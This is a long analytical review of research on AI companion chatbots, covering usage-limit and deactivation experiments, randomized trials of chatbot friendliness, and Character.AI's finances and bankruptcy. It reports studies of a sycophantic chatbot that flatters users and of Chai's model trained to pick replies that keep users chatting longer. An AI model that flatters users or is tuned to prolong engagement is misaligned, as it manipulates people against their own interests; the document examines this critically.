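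The effects on well-being were modest. The payment raised an overall index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people concentrated better and were less distracted. The limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Neither had a significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression, though a few weeks may be too short to see one.

### Short waits before a limit can be lifted

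A limit that nobody can lift may stop someone on a night when they have a good reason to continue, and lead them to abandon the tool. But users can immediately override the limits in Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, so those limits may have very little effect.

As a compromise, Allcott and colleagues discuss letting people extend a limit only after a short wait. In the 2020 experiment, people with the limit tool were in five groups of about equal size. One could extend a limit immediately, three had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and one could not extend it at all. The idea is that if temptation fades quickly, someone deciding whether to start chatting in two minutes will choose much as they would have that morning.

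The wait could also help to separate the models. Suppose that User A sets no limit, while aware versions of B and C each set a limit of one hour. Suppose too that B gives extra weight only to the next minute or so, and that C's hot mode lasts all evening. The average hours a night would be:

| Wait before lifting the limit | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Two minutes | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
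| Until the next day | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With no wait, B overrides the limit as soon as it appears. With a two-minute wait, the extra chat and its harm are both in the future, so B weighs them equally and stops. C waits two minutes and keeps chatting. If C's hot mode usually passed within 20 minutes, a longer wait would help C too, so comparing waits of different lengths could show how long the urge lasts.

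As of June 2026, Allcott and colleagues had not published the results for each wait, so the case for short waits is still mainly theoretical. *Just One More Clip* models short-video users as repeatedly tempted by the next clip, with self-control getting worse when each clip ends before the temptation has passed. A companion replies within seconds, so the next message could tempt a user in the same way, and a brief pause might interrupt the sequence.

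The evidence on stricter limits is mixed. *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on self-control tools, reports that stricter tools generally reduced screen time more in earlier studies. But about 4% of the people with limits in the 2020 experiment permanently opted out of them, even though most could get more time after a wait.

*Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes a series of online experiments and warns that people who set the maximum time they would accept may end up spending longer, while believing that the limit works. In the last experiment, however, people who chose limits of 10 to 40 seconds spent less time than people with no limit. We can infer little about a whole evening from limits this short, and the 12-week experiment is a better guide to daily use. Still, if a companion app suggested a generous three-hour limit, some users might treat it as a target.

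### Two weeks without ChatGPT

The experiment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* ran between May and July 2026. Researchers from Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest to give them up for one day. The pay was $40 a week, or $80 for completing the full two weeks.

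A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT history for messages sent from other devices. Among people who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group fully complied.

People who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. They also reported more in-person contact and more social support. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly at either point.

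The researchers suggest that AI assistants replace small exchanges between people. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they could not ask ChatGPT. This explanation is reasonable, but only 7.7% of the two-week group's written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

#### Why it is weak evidence of habit

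At the follow-up, people in the two-week group reported spending less time with AI than those in the one-day group, by 0.43 standard deviations. This difference resembles the habit effect in the social media experiment, but the ChatGPT usage records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or time.

The records are more trustworthy than people's impressions. Someone who has just earned $80 for avoiding AI may feel that they use it less, or may say so because they think the researchers want to hear it. The two-week group's recorded time fell by an average of 68 minutes over two weeks compared with before the experiment. But there was no clear difference between the two-week and one-day groups, so the fall cannot be attributed to the break.

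The records also do not rule out that ChatGPT is habit-forming. Only about half of the participants shared them, and the estimate for time spent is too imprecise to distinguish no effect from one as large as people reported.

If use did return to normal, the lasting fall in loneliness needs another explanation. People may have renewed friendships during the two weeks and kept them up afterwards. They may also have answered the questions about loneliness, like those about use, in the way they thought the researchers wanted. The one-day control group reduces this risk because its members also gave up AI, but two weeks is a much more noticeable commitment than one day.

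#### Why it says little about companions

Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants. Only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of participants had never used AI for social purposes. When participants lost access, they lost help with tasks and sometimes asked a person instead. Companion users would lose the conversation itself and might have nobody to turn to. Their loneliness could fall further than in this experiment, or it could rise.

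The experiment also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, including some of the people who matter most here. They may be addicted or may simply value the product highly, and the experiment could not distinguish the two. It did not offer participants limits on use or a choice between different payments, so it does not measure self-control problems.

Robayo-Pinzon, Rojas-Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence*, tried to measure how much chatbots are worth to people. They asked 420 university students in Bogotá to make hypothetical choices between using AI tools and receiving money, from about $2.41 to $24.12, to go without them for one, two or four weeks.

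When offered hypothetical immediate payments, students asked for about half as much money to give up AI for four weeks as for one week. These answers are hard to accept as true valuations, because giving up AI for four weeks includes giving it up for the first week. Robayo-Pinzon and colleagues suggest that the students mainly valued AI's immediate usefulness, but the students may also not have thought hard about hypothetical offers. The amounts they asked for were not significantly related to their scores on an AI dependence scale. The study therefore gives little indication of what real payments would reveal about chatbot users, let alone people attached to a companion.

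### The missing experiment on companions

No published experiment appears to have offered companion users limits or payments to cut down, though some users want to. Namvarpour and colleagues found teenagers on Reddit asking each other how to quit Character.AI or use it less. The researchers proposed personalised limits but did not test any.

A useful experiment would recruit people who already spend an hour or more a day with an AI companion, including those who use ChatGPT for company. Researchers would record their use of every chatbot on every device, since people might otherwise move their conversations to one the researchers could not see. One lottery would decide who was offered payment for each hour avoided, with three weeks' notice. Another would decide who was offered limits on their use, with different waits before they could lift them.

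Each morning, participants would say how long they wanted to chat that evening and how long they expected to. The researchers could compare these answers with each evening's records. With a company's help, they could also randomise the timing of notifications.

The payment would need more thought than it did for social media, because a person who regards a character as a partner might refuse to cut down at all for $2.50 an hour. Refusing would not be a sign of addiction if they would have made the same choice in advance. Offering several prices would help show how highly people value the companion, and the limits would show whether they want to restrain themselves.

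Some participants would be relying on a companion for comfort, so paying people to reduce their use gradually would probably be safer than asking them to stop at once. Anyone who became distressed should be able to leave without losing all the money.

List, Samek and Song (2025) registered a similar experiment with adolescents in *Reducing Adolescent Social Media Use*. It is under way, tests payments and commitment devices, and runs until the end of 2027. It covers only social media, but it could show whether teenagers want limits at all. The 2020 experiment could not show this because it included only adults.

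Experiments with companions have instead assigned people to start or continue chatting. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, asked people to use Replika over three weeks. Such trials can show how attachment develops and whether chatting makes people more or less lonely, but not how much established users would cut down if given the means.

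## Trials that assign people to chat daily for weeks

People who chat with an AI companion every night may have been lonelier than others before they started, so comparing them with non-users cannot show how chatting affects them. Several research teams have avoided this problem by paying adults to chat for a few minutes a day and randomly assigning each person a kind of chatbot. Because the researchers decided how much everyone had to chat, these trials are little help in explaining why some people chat for hours.

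### A chatbot with adjustable friendliness

Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative of these trials, in the UK, between April and June 2025. They asked 2,028 adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten stayed to the end. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and the researchers set its friendliness at one of five levels.

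To do this, they altered the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained a pattern of numbers associated with trying to build a relationship with the user, so that adding the pattern made the chatbot warmer and subtracting it made it colder.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but participants could have overridden it by telling the chatbot to act more like a tool. In the researchers' tests, such requests easily changed the manner of models given written instructions but hardly affected strongly steered models.

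Two of the five settings made the chatbot friendlier than the original model, two made it colder, and one left it unchanged. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters, such as health and relationships, or UK policy debates. They randomly assigned half the participants to a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations and the other half to one that started afresh each day.

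### Liking and wanting over four weeks

Participants rated the chatbot after every conversation on scales from 0 to 100. The friendly versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for being engaging in the first conversation, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by roughly three points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by slightly more, so people tiring of friendliness explains only about half of the change.

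The researchers measured wanting by asking participants every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Users of the friendly versions were 6 points sadder on average. At the end of the month, they were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI company in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. But participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on, and the decline was faster with friendlier versions.

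Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had risen or fallen:

| | Wanted the AI more | Wanted the AI less |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the AI more | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked the AI less | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. There was one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people given a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 people given a friendly chatbot that discussed personal matters instead of a cold one that discussed politics.

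The difference between friendly and cold chatbots is better evidence than the overall 23% of participants who came to like the AI less but want it more. The researchers sorted people only by the direction of their trends, so someone whose liking fell very slightly counted as liking the AI less. Sadness at parting also rose in every group, by about 2 points a week, which put over two-thirds of participants in the "wanted more" category. One extra case for every 23 people is a difference of about 4 percentage points. Combined with the reported odds ratio, it implies that about 21% of people with cold chatbots showed the pattern, compared with 25% of those with friendly ones. Most people who showed the pattern would probably have done so even with a cold chatbot.

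The trial had one measure of attachment that required participants to give up time. After the last session, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Saying goodbye earned no extra pay, but 44% did it. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of a separate group of 1,506 people who had chatted only once. However, users of the friendly and cold versions did not clearly differ on average, so this measure gives little support to the survey results on friendliness.

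### The effects of friendliness, memory and topic

The effects were strongest at moderate friendliness. On a scale where 0 is the unaltered model and 1 the friendliest, the setting at 0.5 produced the highest ratings, the most attachment and the greatest wish for future AI company, while the friendlier setting put some people off. The median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, not far below that peak. A maker who wants attached users would therefore have no reason to make a model extremely friendly, and a rule that covered only extreme displays of affection would miss the designs with the largest effects.

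Giving the chatbot memory made little difference. Participants noticed it, scoring the chatbot 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember them, against 33 without memory, and they saw a chatbot with memory as slightly more like a friend. But memory did not make the chatbot more likeable or engaging, and it had no detectable effect on mental health. This may be partly because a friendly chatbot gives people the impression that it knows them. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the friendly versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the cold ones.

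This is some evidence against treating memory as the main source of attachment, as a proposed EU rule might, but it comes from short chats over one month. Someone who has spent two years telling a character about their marriage would lose much more than these participants if the character's memory disappeared.

Friendliness had no detectable effect on mental health either. The researchers combined scales for depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social ties into an emotional health score and a social health score. The difference between friendly and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small average effects. Friendly chatbots improved people's mood slightly more during each conversation, but this advantage faded over the weeks.

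The topic mattered more. Unexpectedly, people who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had chatted only once, and found that the personal conversations made no difference while the political ones seemed to help. They suggest that talking to an AI about one's troubles may take the place of something more useful. The comparison with people who chatted once is less reliable than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one chat or a month of chats.

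Other trials are somewhat more favorable to companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a week-long experiment in which chatting relieved loneliness each day, but the relief did not build up. It also reports that a companion designed to support well-being improved students' well-being over six weeks, compared with students who did not get the app. A companion designed this way could well do more good than a general model with a warmer manner.

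In the example of Users A, B and C, everything depends on how much later harm an hour of chat does. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that making a chatbot friendlier adds little or no such harm when people chat for ten minutes a day. The three users chat for nine times as long, and the trial cannot show what happens when chatting starts to replace sleep or evenings with friends.

### Does this support the cue-triggered model?

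Kirk and colleagues interpret their results as wanting diverging from liking, which the cue-triggered model predicts. The trial gives only weak support for the conclusion that companion users resemble User C, who keeps chatting after the enjoyment has gone.

The trial measured wanting only through survey questions. People can be sad when something ends without feeling an urge to continue, just as they can be sad at the end of a holiday without feeling driven to miss their flight. The wish for future AI company seems closer to wanting, but it fits User C even less well. Participants expressed it calmly in a questionnaire, so it is more like a considered preference, whereas User C's problem is doing things at night that C would reject on reflection.

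Participants also could not overuse the chatbot, so the trial contains no overuse for any of the models to explain. The sessions were short, and participants earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing each week. The researchers did not vary a cue, such as the timing of the chatbot's messages.

The sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. If repeated use had been building up a craving, the rise would probably have been steadier. A jump just before access ends looks more like the normal reaction to losing something one values, which User A would feel too.

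The rational addiction model can explain the rest of the pattern, because tolerance and reinforcement can also make liking fall while wanting rises. The results are not evidence for or against present bias, because the researchers did not compare how long people planned to chat with how long they actually chatted.

The trial is better evidence of habit formation, which is part of all three models. People who spent a month with a friendly chatbot wanted more AI company afterward than people who spent a month with a cold one, but in a separate group, a single friendly chat had no detectable effect a month later. These results show only what people said they wanted. The researchers could have seen who came back by leaving the chatbot available for a few weeks after the pay stopped.

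### The OpenAI–MIT trial

A second large trial varied how people talked to a chatbot rather than how friendly the chatbot was. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes how researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any subject the person liked. This made nine groups of roughly 110 people.

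Neither the voice nor the type of conversation significantly affected any of the four main outcomes: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. An earlier summary, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), had reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after controlling for how long people chatted. But participants chose how long to chat after being assigned a voice or text chatbot, and those with a voice tended to chat longer. Comparing voice and text users with equal hours therefore means comparing different kinds of people, which loses the benefit of random assignment.

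On average, participants in all groups were slightly less lonely at the end and spent less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so these changes might have happened anyway.

#### Why heavy use and dependence go together

The trial's best-known result is that the heaviest users, who chose to chat more than they had to, became more emotionally dependent, reported more problematic use and socialised less. This does not prove that heavy use causes dependence, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use.

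The link could run the other way, because someone who already depends on a chatbot will probably use it more. Something else, such as a breakup in the second week, could also lead to both. The researchers adjusted for people's initial scores, but this adjustment is limited because they first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week. By then, the heaviest users may already have been chatting a lot, and any dependence that had developed would be included in their initial scores.

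Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Phang and colleagues write that the team recruited 2,539 people, of whom only 39% finished and earned the $100 payment. The trial would understate the problem if people who felt themselves becoming too attached were more likely to leave, and would overstate how attached an average person becomes if those who disliked the chatbot were.

All three models are compatible with the link between longer use and dependence. User A might chat more during a lonely month and truthfully say that they rely on the chatbot. Users B and C would report trouble controlling their use. To find out whether longer use causes dependence, researchers would have to assign some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for an hour, which could be hard to justify if the researchers expect the hour to do harm.

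### How concentrated emotional use is

OpenAI's usage records show how an average can hide most of the important variation. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Automated classifiers labelled each conversation for signs of emotion, such as expressions of affection or requests for support, and no person read the conversations.

Most of these heavy users showed most of the signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. So even heavy users mostly don't use chatbots for company, and a regulator who looked only at hours would pick out many people who are practising a language or getting help with work.

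The records also show little sign that emotional use generally grows. Among people who used the voice mode on at least 14 days, the share of emotional conversations mostly stayed level or fell, but it clearly rose for a small group. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or a change in those people's lives caused the rise. A falling share is compatible with habit formation, because someone can have more emotional conversations every week while their other uses of ChatGPT grow faster.

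This concentration limits what the OpenAI–MIT trial could detect. The heaviest-using tenth of its participants was about 98 people, an average of 11 per group across the nine groups. If an engaging voice makes only such people dependent, groups that small are far too small to show it. The most common condition in the top tenth was the engaging voice with no set topic. With so few people this could be chance, but it is a reason to study the combination further.

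### Replika compared with word games

One trial directly tested whether an AI companion is more habit-forming than another pastime. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton randomly assigned 183 adults to use Replika or play New York Times word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day. The requirement ended after 21 days, and four weeks later the researchers asked participants whether they had continued.

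Among those who answered, 40 of the 65 people assigned to word games (62%) had kept playing for at least a few days, while 14 of the 65 assigned to Replika (22%) had kept chatting. At the follow-up, 26 were still playing and 6 were still using Replika. Guingrich and Graziano had predicted that the companion would be no more habit-forming than the games, and by this measure the games were clearly more habit-forming.

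Participants earned $110 for completing the study and up to $10 a week extra for using their app every day, so the near-perfect attendance in both groups is not evidence of how attached they were. The follow-up is more useful because by then nobody was paying them to chat or play.

Still, continued use does not necessarily mean that the trial created a habit. Some participants may already have been playing Wordle and would have continued without the trial. To isolate habit, the researchers would have needed to compare each group with people who had never been assigned that app. They also relied on self-reports, which can be wrong, as the difference between reported and recorded use in the ChatGPT experiment suggests.

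The result counts against the idea that a companion hooks most people who try it, but it is less informative about people who seek one out. The researchers recruited through a general survey site and, for privacy reasons, asked the Replika group not to share sensitive information, which rules out much of what attracts people to a companion. If a product with millions of users kept newcomers at the same rate, 6 in 65 or about 9%, and some of them became very heavy users, a large number of people could find it hard to leave even if most found it easy.

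The study also did not measure whether the people who kept using either app used it more than they wanted to, which is what distinguishes User A from the other two.

Replika made no significant difference to loneliness or social health. Its users reported a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the third week.

### Whether chatting changes what people want from each other

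Daily chat could also form a habit by making human company less attractive. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, looked for this effect among the 981 people in the OpenAI–MIT trial. Over the 28 days, participants came to prefer AI more and people less for discussing personal issues, but only when their conversations had turned personal.

In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather tell a human stranger or an AI about an emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again.

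About two-thirds of participants had preferred the AI before they talked to anyone, and the 70% is barely higher than that. Most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a human, found the listener less judgmental than they had feared, and became more willing to choose a human. This result is more hopeful than the paper's emphasis suggests, because five minutes with a stranger changed some people's minds.

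The result also looks like learning. People corrected a mistaken idea of what a conversation would be like, as a rational person would, so the result does not point to a self-control problem.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested a different feature, a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user. The study assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, many of them unwise, such as neglecting sleep.

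People felt more understood by the flattering chatbot as the weeks passed, even though it did not remember earlier conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, that feeling declined at every level of chatbot friendliness. The two trials used different models, topics and questions, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results. People may tire of a chatbot that acts like a friend sooner than of one that agrees with them. Chatbots do not always lose their appeal over time, so the case for a growing gap between wanting and liking is weaker than it would be from Kirk and colleagues' trial alone.

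Users of the flattering chatbot were also less satisfied than users of the neutral one with their contact with other people, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to comparison, since these users felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

If that is right, using a companion could make it more appealing without making it more enjoyable. A chat tonight that makes tomorrow's dinner with a friend slightly less satisfying raises the relative value of chatting tomorrow. A fully rational user would take this into account when deciding how long to chat tonight. A user who did not notice the effect would chat too much and would not think to set a limit, because each evening's choice would seem right both in advance and at the time.

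So far this is more a possibility than a finding. The difference was about 0.2 points, satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually see less of their friends.

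## Character.AI: lasting heavy use and a failing business

Character.AI's users chose to have a companion, unlike participants in paid trials, who may never have wanted one. The evidence on these users and the company is unusually good, because researchers surveyed more than a thousand users and followed up a year later, and the company has had to explain its finances to a bankruptcy court. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, yet the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

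### The same users a year later

For *Living with AI Companions*, a Stanford-led team surveyed 1,182 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. Half had used it for more than a year. About 12 months later, 439 of the 1,182 answered a second survey.

The researchers measured how heavily people used the site with a scale that combined daily time with questions such as whether chatting was part of their routine and whether they would be sorry to lose the characters. People who scored one standard deviation higher at the start scored 0.43 standard deviations higher a year later. They also used chatbots more for companionship (0.32) and were more willing to confide in them (0.28). By then 108 of the 439 had stopped. People who had started one standard deviation higher had nearly twice the odds of continuing.

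The researchers conclude that the different kinds of social use reinforce one another, a stronger claim than their data support. A coefficient of 0.43 means that the heavier users still tended to chat more than the others, which could be true even if everyone was chatting less. One of the links also depends on how companionship is measured. People who gave companionship as their main reason for using the site used it more heavily a year later, but the link disappeared when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots.

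Heavy use that lasts a year is also weak evidence of habit formation. Under User A's habit rule, an extra hour tonight adds half an hour of use tomorrow but less than half a minute a week from now. People who are still heavy users after 12 months probably differ from light users in some lasting way, unless their habit has grown past the kind of threshold Becker and Murphy describe.

All three models allow for lasting differences. User A may still be lonely and still prefer the companion every evening. A naive User B may have planned to quit every month and never done it. User C may still sleep next to the same phone and meet the same cues. The surveys did not compare people's plans with their behaviour, so their results cannot distinguish between the models. Knowing why 108 people stopped would help. Someone who gradually stopped after making new friends looks like A, while someone who quit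 on the fifth attempt looks more like B.

The panel also gives little idea of how much harm an hour of chat does. Use that was one standard deviation heavier at the start was linked, through continued use, to well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. The difference is very small, and unhappiness could have caused the continued use, because the second survey measured use and well-being at the same time.

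### The users who did not come back

Only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey, mainly because the researchers could not contact the 60% or so who had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Of the roughly 478 people still on the site, 92% took part, so few seem to have refused.

However, heavier users were less likely to return. For each standard deviation of heavier use at the start, the odds of returning were more than a third lower, so the panel lost a disproportionate number of heavy users, the people who matter most here. The researchers corrected for this by estimating each person's chance of returning, partly from how many tasks they had previously completed on Prolific. The correction assumes that this number is not independently linked to later chatbot use, but it might be, since people who spend all day on online tasks may also have more time to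 chat.

Because of these gaps, the panel is better evidence about who continued than about how many did. A quarter of those who returned to the panel had stopped chatting. If everyone who went missing was still chatting, the true share who had stopped would be 9%; if they had all stopped, it would be 72%. The panel also began with established users, so it can't show how many newcomers become heavy ones.

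### Growth, and the end of open-ended chat for minors

Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company raised $150 million in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation. Karandeep Anand later said, as chief executive, that it had 20 million monthly users. They spent an average of 80 minutes a day chatting, which The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares with 84 minutes for YouTube and 70 for Instagram.

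In October 2025, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day and said it would end such chats for them by 25 November. Colin Adams, the current chief executive, told the court that removing this access took several months (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*).

A two-hour cap wouldn't affect Users A and B, because neither stays that long. It would cut User C's hot evenings from three hours to two, which would reduce C's average loss from 0.5 to 0.125 a night. Under a full ban, A would lose 1.125 a night and B would lose 0.375, but C would lose nothing, because C's evenings are worth zero on average. So a ban makes most sense if an hour of use harms teenagers much more than these examples assume, or if a teenager's own plan is a poor guide to what is good for them.

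According to Adams's declaration, the company has 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of 120 minutes a day on the site. Compared with Anand's figures, the number of users fell by 40%, but total hours fell by only about 10%. The average could have risen without anyone chatting for longer. If the 8 million who left had averaged 20 minutes a day, the average for the rest would already have been 120. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, though, and Adams does not say whether the newer one includes minors. People in the Stanford panel reported much less time, with an average answer at the start between "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes" a day.

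### When an hour of chat pays

Character.AI earns money from subscriptions at $9.99 a month, from advertising, which it introduced inside the app in mid-2025, and from paid extras, which followed in early 2026. Each reply also costs it computing. Before salaries and other costs, its monthly profit on an average user is:

price × share who subscribe + hours × (advertising per hour − computing per hour)

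Suppose that 3% of users pay $10 a month, and that each hour of use earns 2 cents from advertising and costs 3 cents in computing. Subscriptions then bring in an average of 30 cents per user a month, and the company loses a cent on each hour of use. It breaks even if users average 30 hours a month and loses 20 cents per user if they average 50. At 100 hours, 10% of users would have to subscribe for the company to break even.

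The bankruptcy filings provide rough real figures to replace these numbers. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million and advertising $2.5 million in August 2026, according to Rijo. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts computing costs at $56.1 million from January to August, or about $7 million a month.

| | Illustrative case | Character.AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
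| Hours per user a month | 50 | 60 |
| Share who subscribe | 3% | 2.3% |
| Subscription income per user | 30 cents | 23 cents |
| Advertising per hour | 2 cents | 0.35 cents |
| Computing per hour | 3 cents | 0.97 cents |
| Profit per user a month | −20 cents | −14 cents |

The share who subscribe is calculated as if every subscriber paid the full price. This implies about 280,000 subscribers, twice the 139,000 that Rijo gives for December 2024. The hourly figures are calculated as if every monthly user chats for two hours every day. If the two-hour average covers only the days on which people open the app, total hours are lower, and advertising and computing per hour are both higher.

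Advertising covered only about 36% of the cost of computing. This ratio is more reliable because it does not depend on the number of hours. Even with subscriptions included, revenue did not cover the cost of computing. About 3.8% of users would have had to subscribe to close that gap, and 9% to 10% to cover all the company's costs.

### Which users each kind of income rewards

A company funded by advertising earns money from the hours people spend on its product, whether or not they regret them. Users A, B and C each average 1.5 hours a night, so the company earns the same from all three.

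A subscription bought calmly in advance is different, because people will pay more for evenings they expect to be good. The table shows the most that aware users would give up for access to the companion, in the same units as their other gains and losses.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value per night without a limit | 1.125 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Value per night with an optional one-hour limit | 1.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

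If a company funded by subscriptions offered a limit, it could charge B a third more and win C as a customer. It would also use a third less computing for each of them, since the limit cuts their average use from 1.5 hours to one. A company funded by advertising would lose a third of its income from B and C if it offered the same limit.

Ichihashi and Kim (2023) reach a similar result in *Addictive Platforms*, a theoretical paper on companies that compete for attention. In their model, making a service more addictive makes it less worthwhile to join but makes extra time on it more tempting for those who have joined. When attention is scarce, more competition can lead companies to make their services more addictive to take time from each other. Being able to charge users can lead companies to make their services less addictive, because people will pay more for a service that is worth joining.

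The argument for subscriptions is weaker if users are naive. If B and C are naive, each already expects the evening to be worth 0.5, so neither would pay extra for a limit. They may also keep paying for months after they first plan to cancel. Paid extras could be worse, because people can buy them during a session, and C in hot mode would pay any price for another hour. Subscriptions and advertising account for all of Character.AI's reported $5.3 million income in August, so extras either earned very little or appear under another heading.

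Subscription companies can also profit from users' attachment even when those users don't spend long hours chatting. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) argue in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* that companion companies sell continuity, because users must keep paying for full access to a relationship they have come to rely on. Character.AI's paid plan, for instance, includes better memory. A person who chats for ten minutes a day but can't bear to lose a character might be an ideal subscriber. A subscription company therefore still has a reason to make leaving hard, although this doesn't make the payment a mistake, since User A would also pay to keep something valuable.

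The chats themselves may also be worth something. Eom and colleagues describe a loop in which companies use intimate conversations to improve their models, and the improved models draw out more such conversations. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, notes that the bankruptcy sale offered the company's models, training data and users' private conversations. Nobody has published a separate price for the conversations, so it is hard to say whether their value approaches the cost of computing the replies.

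### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

A company can directly train its companion app to keep users chatting for longer. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a rival app, did this. The team used records of how users had reacted to past replies to train a second model, which scores possible replies by how likely they are to keep a conversation going. The chatbot drafts several replies to each message, and the app sends the highest-scoring one.

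In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, choosing among replies made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. This is strong evidence that a chatbot maker can greatly increase engagement by this method alone, without anyone deciding to write, for example, a plea to stay when the user tries to leave.

It does not show whether the longer conversations were better for users. Users A, B and C would look identical in the training data unless the company also asked how long they had meant to stay. The scoring model therefore learns to favor whatever lengthens conversations, including anything that does so only for B and C.

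Longer conversations also cost more to run, and generating several replies for each one sent multiplies the computing required. At Character.AI's 2026 prices, this kind of training would have increased losses on free users unless it also turned enough of them into subscribers.

### Selling people control over the design

There is some evidence that users will pay more for an app they use less. In *The impact of behavioral design and users’ choice on smartphone app usage*, Timko and Adena (2026) ran a field experiment with a smartphone app. One version included behavioural design, meaning features intended to make people do things that earn the company money, mainly spending more time on the app. People used it for twice as long as a version without those features. When Timko and Adena explained the features simply and let people adjust them, use fell and people were willing to pay more for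 the app.

This is what one would expect from aware users like B and C, who value a product more once it stops them from overusing it. It is not proof, because A might also pay more for adjustable settings. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people want to spend all the time that a persuasive design leads them to spend.

The result is encouraging for a company in Character.AI's position. The company lost about 0.63 cents on each hour of use after advertising. Halving use from 60 hours a month to 30 would therefore have saved about 19 cents per user, more than the 14 cents it was losing on each user before salaries and other costs. This assumes that just as many people would have subscribed and that computing costs would have fallen in line with use. At least the first assumption is doubtful, because the subscribers were probably among the heaviest users. Timko and Adena's participants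 also had no relationship with a character to protect, and companion users might care less about adjustable features than about whether the character remembers them.

### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs, possible legal liabilities and regulators' demands. According to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026), it still had about $59.4 million in the bank, enough to cover its losses for roughly seven months. Most of its staff had already accepted jobs at Disney.

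Reports of the sale give several prices because there were two deals, and one price rose at auction:

| Price | Buyer and what it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million, plus some liabilities | Opening bid by Smirks and Pangs Acquisition for the app and the business |
| $24.7 million | Cash part of its winning bid |
| Over $32 million | The whole winning bid, including non-cash items |
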